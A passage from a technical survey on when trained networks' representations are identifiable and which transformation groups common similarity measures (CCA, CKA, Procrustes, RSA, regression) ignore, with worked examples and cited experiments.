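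Shifting every activation by a vector t adds t · w(y) to the logit of token y, where w(y) is that token's weight vector in the last layer. If the last layer also has a bias for each token, changing the bias can cancel this addition, and the activations are identifiable only up to an affine map. Without a bias, the origin is also meaningful, because an activation of zero gives every token the same probability.

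The theorem covers only the activation passed to the output layer. Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, and found that the last layer correlated much more strongly across models than three earlier layers did. Chance overlap can't explain the gap, because every layer had the same number of inputs and retained components. But the four models differ in width and in their predictions, so the experiment tested a looser claim than the theorem.

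### Models of different widths

Without the diversity condition, two models can assign the same probabilities even though no affine map relates their final activations. Suppose a model has width 3 and all its output vectors have the same third coordinate. The third coordinate of the activation then adds the same amount to every token's score, so that coordinate can be any function of the text without affecting the probabilities.

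Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, handle such cases by removing from each activation the part orthogonal to every difference between output vectors, and from each such difference the part orthogonal to every activation. They prove that two models have the same probabilities exactly when suitably matched invertible linear maps relate the remaining parts. The models may differ in width, but the remaining parts must have the same dimension, which equals the rank of the table of log-ratios with a row for each input and a column for each token. If a model of width 1,000 and one of width 2,000 have identical outputs, this dimension is at most 1,000 in both.

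Marconato and colleagues use this result to ask which linear properties are shared by all models with the same output distribution. One candidate is that the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Considering only the components that affect the output, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" after every possible text. Since this condition depends only on probabilities, it holds for all such models or for none. It is also very strict, so we should expect parallelism to hold only approximately in real models.

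A similar result covers linear probes. A model represents a question q, such as whether a text is in English, linearly if, in the directions relevant to the possible answers, its activation after a text s followed by q is an affine function of its activation after s alone. A linear probe on the activation for s can then reproduce the model's own probabilities of "yes" and "no". Either all models with the same output distribution have this property or none do, provided that these directions lie in the parts of the representation that affect the output.

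Marconato and colleagues point out that these results don't fully explain why plots of the leading principal components often show parallel differences in the whole space, which the theorem doesn't guarantee unless the diversity condition holds. Either the condition holds in those models or something else about training favours such solutions. They also note that softmax gives every text a non-zero probability, but some texts never occur, so no model of this form can match real text exactly.

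### A final RMSNorm leaves only rotations and reflections

An arbitrary invertible matrix can still change the angles between final activations, but most language models apply RMSNorm before the output layer, and this rules out most matrices. Suppose we move the norm's gains into the output vectors, as in the proof by Ashkboos and colleagues, and ignore the small constant ε. Every final activation then has length √d in both models. If the diversity condition holds, h′(x) = Ah(x), and equal lengths imply

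h(x)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)h(x) = 0 for every x.

The symmetric matrix AᵀA − I has d(d+1)/2 unknown entries, and each input gives one linear equation for them. If enough of these equations are independent, the only solution is zero, so AᵀA = I and A is a rotation or reflection. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same argument for encoders with unit-length activations.

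We can also see this from the log-ratios Lᵀh(x). The activations lie on a sphere, so the log-ratios lie on an ellipsoid. Enough of these points determine the ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid determines the inner product, which the softmax alone does not determine.

For d = 768, this takes at least 295,296 inputs, which is also the number of conditions that isometry equivalence adds to affine equivalence. For d = 4,096, it takes about 8.4 million. The inputs needn't be in a researcher's sample, since the two models are assumed to agree on all possible texts, but they must be varied. For example, if the only activations in two dimensions were (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 would preserve every length but raise the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.5.

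For models of the same width, the output distribution determines every cosine between final activations when the inputs are varied enough. It also determines the angles between differences of output vectors, because A⁻ᵀ = A when A is a rotation or reflection. Both results require removing the gains from the activations first. If each model keeps its own gains, the connecting matrix is D′QD⁻¹, where Q is a rotation or reflection and D and D′ are the diagonal matrices of gains. This product is generally not a rotation or reflection.

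### Contrastive learning on a sphere

*Contrastive learning* trains an encoder f on pairs of related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph. The widely used InfoNCE loss trains f to identify the partner of x when it is mixed in with unrelated inputs. Each candidate x̃ gets a score f(x) · f(x̃)/τ, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here τ is a fixed constant and all activations have the same length.

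Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove that such an encoder can recover the hidden variables, or *latents*, that produced the data, up to a rotation or reflection and one scale factor. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- the latents z are spread uniformly over a sphere;
- the latent z̃ of a related input has a density proportional to exp(κ z · z̃), so partners are more likely the closer they lie, equally in all directions;
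- different latents never produce the same input;
- the encoder is flexible enough to match this density, minimises the loss exactly and sees infinitely many unrelated inputs.

In this limit, the loss is smallest when the model's distribution over partners equals the true one, which means f(x) · f(x̃)/τ = κ z · z̃. The encoder therefore preserves all inner products between latents up to a constant factor, so it must recover the latents up to a rotation or reflection and a scale factor.

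The group is smaller than for an ordinary softmax because the same encoder produces both sides of each inner product. In an ordinary softmax, a change A in the activations can be undone by A⁻ᵀ in the output vectors, but here there are no separate output vectors to compensate. If two encoders give the same probabilities, their scores for a given x can differ only by a constant. If their outputs also have the same length and they use the same τ, the score of x with itself is the same in both, so the constant is zero and all inner products agree. This argument needs no assumption about the latents. The assumptions about the data matter because they ensure that optimal encoders match one distribution and connect the activations to the latents.

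Sampling must also be varied enough. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that otherwise some non-orthogonal maps of the latents can reach a lower contrastive loss than any rotation or reflection. Zimmermann and colleagues report that their findings hold even under severe violations of the assumptions, but in that case they claim only an affine relation between latents and activations. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that linearity is more robust than the preservation of angles.

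Training can rule out rotations only if the data single out particular axes. *DSReg* (2026) explains that rotating latents that have a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions leaves the distribution unchanged, so no criterion based on that distribution alone can detect the rotation. Paired data can distinguish the axes if some latents vary more within a pair than others. *InfoNCE* (2024) proves that a suitably adapted loss then leaves only rotations and reflections among latents that vary equally.

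Other objectives determine the representation only up to a larger group of transformations. Zimmermann and colleagues prove identifiability only up to an affine map for latents in a convex region, such as a box, when the density of partners falls off exponentially with a distance. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) also proves affine identifiability for models that predict later latents from earlier ones.

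| Setting | Main conditions | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax output, two models of equal width | equal probabilities, diversity | an invertible matrix |
| The same with a final RMSNorm, gains removed | also enough varied activations | a rotation or reflection |
| Contrastive, latents on a sphere | uniform latents, partners equally spread in all directions | a rotation or reflection and one scale |
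| Contrastive, latents vary unequally within pairs | a loss adapted to the unequal variation | rotations and reflections within groups of latents |
| Contrastive, latents in a convex region | uniform latents, a loss that uses the true distance | an affine map |
| Prediction of later latents | the assumed form of the prediction errors is correct, predictions cover the latent space | an affine map |

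The first two rows compare two models. The other rows compare a model with the latents that generated its data, but they also apply to two models that recover the same latents.

### Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) therefore defines *near-identifiability*, which requires retrained representations to agree up to a simple group and a small distortion. Whether nearly equal outputs lead to nearly equivalent representations depends on how one measures the difference between outputs.

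The difference between two models' output distributions is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' final activations are far from linearly related. They start from a model whose activations form one cluster per label, each near that label's output vector, and construct a second model by rearranging the clusters and output vectors together. Both models give the same label the highest probability for every input, but they differ in which other labels come close. Making all the output vectors longer pushes the highest probability towards 1 in both models, so this difference has less and less effect on the probabilities.

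In the simulation, increasing the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations never exceeded 0.001, so they had almost no linear relationship. The construction also works with activations of constant length, so a final RMSNorm would not prevent it.

The KL divergence between two models can be small even when their log-probabilities differ greatly, because it weights each log-ratio by the label's probability. If a label has probability 10⁻⁶ in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other, their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but this adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the log-ratios of d + 1 tokens, however unlikely those tokens are. In language modelling, only a few next tokens are usually plausible, so most of these log-ratios involve tokens that barely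 affect the loss.

Nielsen and colleagues propose a *log-likelihood variance distance* that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. For each label, it standardises both models' log-probabilities and measures how much their difference varies across inputs. It then takes the largest value over all labels but one, along with similar terms that compare inputs. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2dε. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence approached zero.

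The guarantee is weak for wide models. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε < 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for d = 2 but about 0.00065 for d = 768. The bound was uninformative for the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Those networks were image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations. In one pair, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Networks can therefore perform almost equally well with different representations, but the outputs of these two were not nearly equal, as the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Having only two dimensions also forces the ten classes into some arrangement around the origin, which wider activations may avoid.

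Larger networks may be more consistent across training runs. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five hidden widths, from 16 to 256, on an artificial task with points in the plane, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar representations, and their output distributions were closer under the new distance. In an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, Roeder and colleagues found that linear similarity between contrastive models grew with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

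### Hidden layers of linear networks

No comparable theorem covers the inner layers of a deep network, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of these layers as an open problem. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study the small case of a linear network with one hidden layer, y = W₂W₁x, and derive exact formulas for all the weights that minimise the squared error on a training set.

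Two optimal networks can differ by more than an invertible matrix at the hidden layer. One network's hidden layer may carry input information that the task doesn't need and that W₂ removes, while the other's hidden layer doesn't carry it. Linear regression can then predict the second network's activations from the first's, but not the first's from the second's. Braun and colleagues found that such differences affected regression scores more than whether the networks computed the same function did.

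Minimising certain norms as well reduces this freedom. Among the optimal solutions, those that minimise ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the training inputs, all have the same uncentred Gram matrix of hidden activations, so the hidden representation is unique up to a rotation or reflection. The same is true of those that minimise ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², but their Gram matrix generally differs from the first. The two matrices are equal if the inputs are whitened.

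These norms control sensitivity to noise in the weights. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with weights a and b, and a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. Every pair with ab = 1 fits the example perfectly. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to both weights gives an expected squared error of σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴. For small σ, this is about 2σ² at a = b = 1, but about 100σ² at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Noise in the input has the same effect in both cases, because it is multiplied by ab = 1 before it reaches the output.

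Braun and colleagues prove that this contrast holds for all networks of this type. Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data both constrain the overall function W₂W₁ but leave the hidden representation largely free. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the solutions most robust to weight noise are exactly those with the smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².

They then tested networks with 1,024 ReLU units on images of handwritten digits. In one demonstration, they reshaped the hidden activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also altered eight networks trained from small initial weights in ways that kept their outputs on the data exactly the same, such as rescaling units or adding units with no outgoing weight. When noise was added to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered networks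 than in the originals.

The theory describes the available solutions but does not predict which of them gradient descent finds. It does suggest why separately trained networks might share their hidden geometry even though the task does not require it. Training often includes a penalty on the size of the weights, which favours solutions that all have the same Gram matrix.

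## Which group does each measure of similarity assume?

Work by Braun and colleagues suggests that networks trained with a weight penalty may end up with the same geometry in their hidden layers. Checking this on real networks requires a similarity measure, and every such measure ignores some group of transformations. If affine maps don't change a measure's score, a high score can't show that two networks share angles or distances.

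Klabunde and colleagues call a measure invariant to a group if we can transform X by one member of the group and Y by a different member without changing the score. The next table applies this definition to five common measures. The formulas for CCA and CKA come from Kornblith and colleagues, and those for the two shape distances come from Williams and colleagues. X and Y are centred n-by-d matrices with independent columns. The columns of Q_X are perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space of X. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M, and nuc(M) is the sum of its singular values.

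| Measure | Formula | Largest of the three groups it ignores | What a perfect score implies on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared canonical correlation) | ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / d | affine maps | affine equivalence |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | similarity transformations | similarity equivalence |
| Angular shape distance | arccos( nuc(YᵀX) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) ) | similarity transformations | similarity equivalence |
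| Agreement of Euclidean nearest neighbours | average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks | similarity transformations | the same k neighbours for every input |
| Procrustes distance | √( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 nuc(YᵀX) ) | isometries | isometry equivalence |

The neighbour measure can be unchanged by a group of transformations without detecting equivalence under that group. Two representations can agree on every input's ten nearest neighbours and still have different shapes. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version, the *triplet similarity index*, in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. The index is how often two networks agree, for three random inputs, on whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. If there are no ties, it is 1 exactly when the k nearest neighbours match for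 every k from 1 to n − 2. Many researchers find neighbours by cosine instead of Euclidean distance. Rotations, reflections and scaling don't change the cosine version of the neighbour measure, but shifts can, so it fits none of the three groups.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is invariant to more transformations than CCA, because no invertible map changes it, even a nonlinear one. Kornblith and colleagues reject it for this reason, since in a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers is the same.

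### Regression, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Linear regression treats the two networks differently. When we predict X from Y, the share of variance explained is ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖². The score depends on Y only through its column space, so invertible affine maps of Y don't change it. It also depends on the variances of X, so only similarity transformations of X are guaranteed to preserve it. Suppose X has a topic unit with variance 100 and an uncorrelated tense unit with variance 1, and Y predicts the topic unit perfectly and the tense unit not at all. The score is 100/101, or about 0.99. Multiplying the tense unit by 10 raises its variance to 100 and lowers the score to 0.5.

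An affine map can change which components SVCCA keeps, as the earlier topic-and-tense example showed, so SVCCA is invariant to affine maps only when they leave the kept subspace the same. Similarity transformations preserve each component's share of the variance, so they never change which components SVCCA keeps.

*Projection-weighted CCA*, which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio introduced, gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of X. Each weight is a sum of the absolute inner products between a canonical variable and the individual neurons, and this sum depends on the choice of axes. Rotating X can therefore change the score, though it changes neither ordinary CCA nor regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that if we square the correlations, and square each inner product before summing, the measure becomes regression and no longer depends on the axes.

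### CKA is CCA weighted by variance

The *singular value decomposition* factors X as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, …. Each column contains the positions of the n inputs along one principal direction, rescaled to give the column unit length. Σ contains the singular values, and their squares λ₁, λ₂, … are proportional to the variance along each direction. V is a rotation or reflection of the activation space.

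For CCA, we can use U as Q_X, so the score is the sum of all squared inner products between a direction of X and a direction of Y, divided by d:

CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / d,

with primes for Y. For CKA, substituting both decompositions into YᵀX gives V′Σ′U′ᵀUΣVᵀ. The outer matrices V′ and Vᵀ don't affect the norm, and the diagonal matrices multiply each inner product by two singular values. Squaring and normalising gives the formula that Kornblith and colleagues derive:

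CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ(uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / ( √Σλᵢ² √Σλ′ⱼ² ).

CKA therefore contains the same terms as CCA but weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances. Suppose one network has a topic unit with variance 100 and a tense unit with variance 1. We compare it with three other two-unit networks, in which different features are always uncorrelated:

| Second network | CCA | CKA | Cosine of the angular shape distance |
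|---|---|---|---|
| topic 100, sentence length 1 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| language 100, tense 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| topic 100, tense 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

CCA gives the first two networks the same score, although one shares the dominant feature and the other only the faint one. Kornblith and colleagues regard this as CCA's main fault, because they found that the large principal components are similar across separately trained networks.

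The last two columns differ even though both measures are invariant to the same group. The shape distance adds up the singular values of YᵀX, while CKA adds up their squares. A feature with 1% of the variance contributes about 1% to the shape distance's cosine but only about 0.01% to CKA. A CKA near 1 therefore doesn't show that the two networks share such a feature, even if the output depends strongly on it. Thrash and colleagues' pruning results suggest that the output can depend strongly on low-variance features, since variance alone was a poor guide to which directions mattered for the output.

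### Why a true distance requires isometries

A true distance is symmetric, is zero only between equivalent representations, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third network is never shorter than the direct route. Clustering methods often rely on these properties. Williams and colleagues prove that minimising ‖X − YT‖ over all T in a group gives a true distance if every T is an isometry. The proof uses that condition twice:

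- *Symmetry.* Suppose T brings Y as close as possible to X. Applying T⁻¹ to both matrices doesn't change the gap between them, so it brings X equally close to Y.
- *Triangle inequality.* Suppose S aligns Z with X, and T aligns Y with Z. Applying T and then S to Y gives one possible alignment with X. Its gap is at most the gap between X and ZS plus the gap between ZS and YTS. The latter equals the gap between Z and YT, because S preserves distances. The best alignment of Y with X can only be closer.

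If the allowed transformations are not isometries, the distance that remains after the best alignment is not even symmetric. Suppose X and Y are single columns with lengths 1 and 10 and an angle of 30 degrees between them, and we allow rescaling. The best multiple of Y is at distance 0.5 from X, but the best multiple of X is at distance 5 from Y. If we allow all invertible matrices, the remaining distance is the unexplained part of a linear regression, which also depends on which representation is fitted to the other.

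Differences that rotations and reflections cannot remove, such as scale, can be removed before aligning. Dividing each centred matrix by its norm removes scale, and minimising the angle over rotations and reflections then gives the angular shape distance. Whitening reduces any affine difference to a rotation or reflection, so whitening the matrices first makes the same procedure invariant to affine transformations. Williams and colleagues show that the resulting angle is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation.

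Whitening magnifies noise in directions with very little variance, so there is also a partial version, which multiplies the centred X by αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2), with α between 0 (full whitening) and 1 (none). At intermediate values of α, the result depends on the scale of the activations, because each singular value σ becomes ασ + (1 − α) and doubling the activations doubles only the first term. The angular distance is therefore invariant to affine maps at α = 0, to similarity transformations at α = 1, and only to isometries in between.

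The arccosine also matters because 1 minus the mean correlation, which people often use as a distance, can violate the triangle inequality. If three networks lie at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, this distance is 0.29 between neighbours and 1 between the first and last, so the path through the middle network is shorter than the direct one. Williams and colleagues tested the corresponding score without whitening and found such violations for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs of image networks. In the brain data, switching to the arccosine also changed which regions a clustering algorithm grouped together.

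### Representational similarity analysis has no fixed group

Representational similarity analysis computes a dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each network and then correlates the two tables. Its group depends on the dissimilarity:

| Dissimilarity between two activations | Transformations that leave the score unchanged |
|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | similarity transformations |
| Euclidean distance after whitening | affine maps |
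| 1 minus the cosine of raw activations | rotations, reflections and scale, but not shifts |
| 1 minus the correlation across units | rotations and reflections that preserve the all-ones axis, scale, and adding one constant to every coordinate |

The correlation in the last row can change under rotation, even though it looks like a geometric quantity. Correlating two activations across units removes their components along the all-ones vector, as LayerNorm does, and a rotation can move other information onto that axis. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation of −0.5. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees turns them into about (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0), which have a correlation of 0.

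The group also depends on how the tables are compared. With Euclidean distances, an ordinary correlation is unaffected by overall scale, and a rank correlation is unaffected by any increasing function applied to the distances. Subtracting one table from the other has neither property, so only isometries are guaranteed to leave the result unchanged. A similar choice arises in CKA with a *Gaussian kernel*, which replaces inner products with a function of distance that falls off beyond a chosen bandwidth. Kornblith and colleagues set the bandwidth to a fraction of the median distance, so rescaling a representation doesn't change the result, as it would with a fixed bandwidth.

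### What the group means for a linear decoder

Downstream layers and human analysts both read activations, often linearly, and a comparison can ask whether they would read the same things from two networks. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect this question to the existing measures. Give each input a target value, and let z be the list of n targets. A linear decoder for X chooses the weights w that maximise

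zᵀXw/n − wᵀGw/2,

where the first term rewards outputs that match the targets and the matrix G sets the penalty on the weights. The solution is w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n. We train a second decoder on Y for the same targets and take the inner product of the two lists of outputs. Harvey and colleagues average this over random targets that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs. After normalising the average like a cosine, they recover familiar measures:

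- If G = bI, the penalty falls on the length of w, and the result is linear CKA.
- If G is the covariance matrix Σ, the penalty falls on the variance of the decoder's outputs, which is wᵀΣw. The result is the mean squared canonical correlation.

Another choice, G = Σ + λI, gives ordinary ridge regression. The average squared difference between the two decoders' outputs then equals the square of GULP, an existing distance.

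The group each measure assumes depends on its penalty. A decoder with a bias can adjust to any affine map and keep its outputs the same, so a penalty on the outputs doesn't change. A penalty on the length of w is unchanged only by rotations, reflections and shifts, and CKA's normalisation then removes the effect of scale. GULP uses ridge regression with a fixed λ and has no such normalisation, so doubling the activations has the same effect as dividing λ by 4. GULP is therefore invariant only to isometries.

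Each measure also assumes a different kind of decoder. With two equally large classes and targets of +1 and −1, the CKA decoder's weights are proportional to the difference between the class means. The CCA decoder is a least-squares fit, which can use large weights to amplify a low-variance feature. CCA therefore better models a decoder that can recover tense from 1% of the variance, while CKA better models one that cannot.

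This interpretation depends on the random targets. Most random labellings of 1,000 sentences are meaningless, and two networks can agree on average but differ on the one property a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues suggest testing specific targets instead. They also show that the best and worst agreement over all targets are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K_XK_Y + K_YK_X)/2, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n and K_Y is defined likewise.

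They use the same framework to compare CKA's decoders with the Procrustes distance P, after scaling both representations to norm 1. If D is the average squared difference between the decoders' outputs, then

P⁴/r ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/r,

where r measures how many directions the difference between the two Gram matrices is spread over. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees similar decoders, but similar decoders don't guarantee a small Procrustes distance. For example, P² can be 1, half its maximum of 2, while r is 100. D then lies between 0.01 and 0.03, although it can reach 2 for other pairs of representations.

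### The layer-matching test of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues also compared the measures by experiment. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another network, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, taking representations at four points within each of 12 sublayers.

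| Measure | Accuracy, convolutional networks | Accuracy, transformers (range over reading points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, two versions | 9.9% and 15.1% | 75.9–90.8% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

The results in the left column strongly supported CKA. On the transformers, however, every measure did far better than chance (about 8%), and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four reading points.

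Layer width is one likely reason for the contrast. Kornblith and colleagues counted each channel at each image position as a separate neuron, so the first layer has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 neurons and the last convolutional layer has 6 × 6 × 64 = 2,304. When two layers differ in width, the wider one determines the chance level of CCA. On the 50,000 training images, that level is about 0.33 for any comparison with a first layer, but about 0.05 between two copies of the last convolutional layer. A late layer can therefore look more similar to an unrelated early layer than to its own counterpart. In the transformers, all layers have the same width and the test used 75,804 tokens, so no layer had this advantage.

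Width also makes the first test easier than it looks. The nine layers before the output have only five different widths, so choosing at random among the layers of the right width would be correct 5 times out of 9 on average, or 56%, without using any activations. This is better than regression but far below CKA's 99.3%, so CKA does detect something that the networks share.

In the transformers, one reading point lies just before LayerNorm's learned gains and another just after them. CCA scored 87.8% at both points because it is invariant to invertible linear maps, and the gains are such a map. Linear CKA rose from 78.6% before the gains to 95.6% after them, so the gains evidently follow a pattern that recurs across training runs. But one can change the gains and compensate in the next weights without affecting the output, so CKA's improvement came from a regularity of training that the network's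 function does not determine.

The test therefore provides evidence about which measures detect reproducible differences between layers. It can't show which group is right, because a measure can score well by detecting any reproducible difference, including one that should be ignored for a given question. The test also didn't include the Procrustes distance. Harvey and colleagues cite later comparisons by Ding and colleagues (2021) and by Cloos and colleagues (2024) in which Procrustes sometimes did better than linear CKA, but add that researchers still don't agree on what "better" should mean here.

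### Outliers and baselines

Soares and colleagues summarise two further complaints about CKA. One, which they attribute to Davari and colleagues (2023), is that a few extreme activations can make perfectly aligned representations appear misaligned. For example, two networks might represent 1,000 inputs identically, with variance spread evenly over 20 directions. If one typical input is then moved very far away in the first network only, it accounts for almost all of that network's variance, and by the formula for CKA the similarity falls from 1 towards √20/999, or about 0.004.

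The same change barely affects CCA. Moving one input changes the column space in at most one dimension, so at width 768 the mean squared correlation stays above 0.998. The triplet index cannot fall below 0.997, because only 0.3% of triplets include the moved input. A low CKA can therefore mean that one input in a thousand is unusual, so it is worth recomputing the score without the longest centred activations before drawing conclusions.

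The other complaint, which they attribute to Cloos and colleagues, is that no fixed threshold separates meaningful scores from spurious ones. We should expect this when the chance level depends on the sample size and on width or effective dimension. Soares and colleagues prove that, if ties are negligible, independent representations have an average triplet index of ½, whatever their width or the number of inputs. This makes a low score easier to interpret, but it doesn't determine how far above ½ a score must be to matter for a given purpose.

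### Symmetries among the stimuli

The measures so far differ in which changes to the activations they ignore. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes functionally equivalent networks whose activations can't be matched by transformations from any group of this kind.

In the simplest example, the stimulus is a direction on a circle, such as the direction an arrow points. Four ReLU units have preferred directions 90 degrees apart, and each responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or not at all if the cosine is negative. An offset φ turns all four preferred directions together. The offset does not affect how well a linear readout can recover the stimulus, because turning the readout by the same amount compensates for it. But the inner product between the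 activations for two stimuli 90 degrees apart is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 at φ = 0 and 0.5 at φ = 45 degrees.

When φ = 0, the stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate one unit, and the four activations are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. When φ = 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units equally, and the activations are the corners of a square. Linear CKA between the two codes is 0.82 on these stimuli. Enlarging the group to all invertible affine maps doesn't make the codes equivalent, because no such map can flatten a tetrahedron into a square.

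Over the whole circle of stimuli, both codes trace the same curve in activation space, but they differ in which stimulus maps to which point on it. Isometries, similarity transformations and affine maps cannot express this difference, because they move each activation but keep it paired with the same input.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general result about symmetries that map the stimuli onto one another without changing how often each occurs. Applying such a symmetry to a network's inputs doesn't affect performance on any task that respects the symmetry, provided that the readout changes to match. But the matrix of inner products between activations stays the same only if the symmetry acts on the activations as a rotation or reflection.

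The effect is small when there are many broadly tuned units. In the circle example with n units, where n is a multiple of 4, the cosine between two activations can vary with φ by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This bound is 0.5 for 4 units and 0.025 for 16. But training can make the effect large again. In one simulation with 15 units, noisy gradient descent gradually aligned the units' weights with four perpendicular directions. In another, a penalty on activity left only four units active.

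They then trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with 15 active units, CKA fell as the difference in offset grew, with a correlation of −0.91. Reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the offset (0.03). The experiment used small networks and a single image, with an artificial, exact symmetry. The similarity matrices of three standard pretrained image models also changed with the starting angle of the rotated images. But recognising objects is not a perfectly symmetric task, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't claim that those representations are functionally equivalent.

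The result limits what a low score can show, but it doesn't make CKA wrong, since the tetrahedron and the square are different shapes. That difference matters to a researcher who wants to know whether single units respond to single stimuli. A researcher interested only in function can align the stimuli as well as the activations. With 180 evenly spaced rotations, changing the offset by a whole number of steps cyclically shifts the rows of Y. Reordering the rows of X and Y in the same way preserves ‖X − Y‖, so the theorem of Williams and colleagues still applies, and minimising over both the cyclic shifts and the rotations of activation space gives a true distance. This requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which researchers rarely do for ordinary text or photographs.

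## What kind of map carries one trained network's activations onto another's?

A similarity score measures how alike two representations are without identifying the map between them. We can learn more by fitting a map in each group of transformations and checking how well it predicts the second network's activations from the first's.

### Comparing the groups on new inputs

Suppose we feed the same n inputs to two networks and fit the best isometry, the best similarity transformation and the best affine map from X to Y. The affine map always has the smallest squared error on those inputs, because the other two maps are also affine. Comparing the groups is therefore informative only on inputs we did not use for fitting.

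A fitted map can have a much larger error on new inputs than on the inputs used to fit it. Suppose Y is a rotation of X plus independent noise of variance σ² in each of 768 coordinates, and the activations are Gaussian. An affine map fitted by least squares on 1,000 inputs then has a mean squared error of 0.23σ² per coordinate on those inputs, but about 4.3σ² on new ones. With 10,000 inputs, the errors are 0.92σ² and 1.08σ². A rotation has about half as many free parameters as an affine map, so noise in the fitting data affects a fitted rotation less.

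A rotation can therefore have a lower error than an affine map on new inputs because there was too little data to fit the affine map well. With enough data, the affine map does at least as well, as long as the new inputs come from the same distribution and we score the same error that the fit minimised. Repeating the comparison with increasing n helps show whether a rotation is enough, which is the case if the two errors become equal. If the affine map's error falls below the rotation's and stays there, the true relation is not a rotation.

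Many researchers measure accuracy after *stitching* instead of squared error. They feed the mapped activations into the later layers of the second network, or into a classifier trained on its activations. This test is lenient because a linear classifier with ten classes depends on at most nine directions, so a map can get all the others wrong without changing any predictions.

To compare networks of different widths, one can pad the narrower activations with zeros, which changes no distances, and then fit a rotation in the wider space. Equivalently, one can fit a rectangular matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which places a 512-dimensional representation inside a 768-dimensional space without changing its shape. The squared error is then at least the variance of the wider activations outside their 512 leading principal directions. A map in the other direction, from 768 to 512 dimensions, must discard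 256 directions, so even a perfect fit would show only that the wider activations predict the narrower ones, not that the two are equivalent.

### Word vectors in different languages

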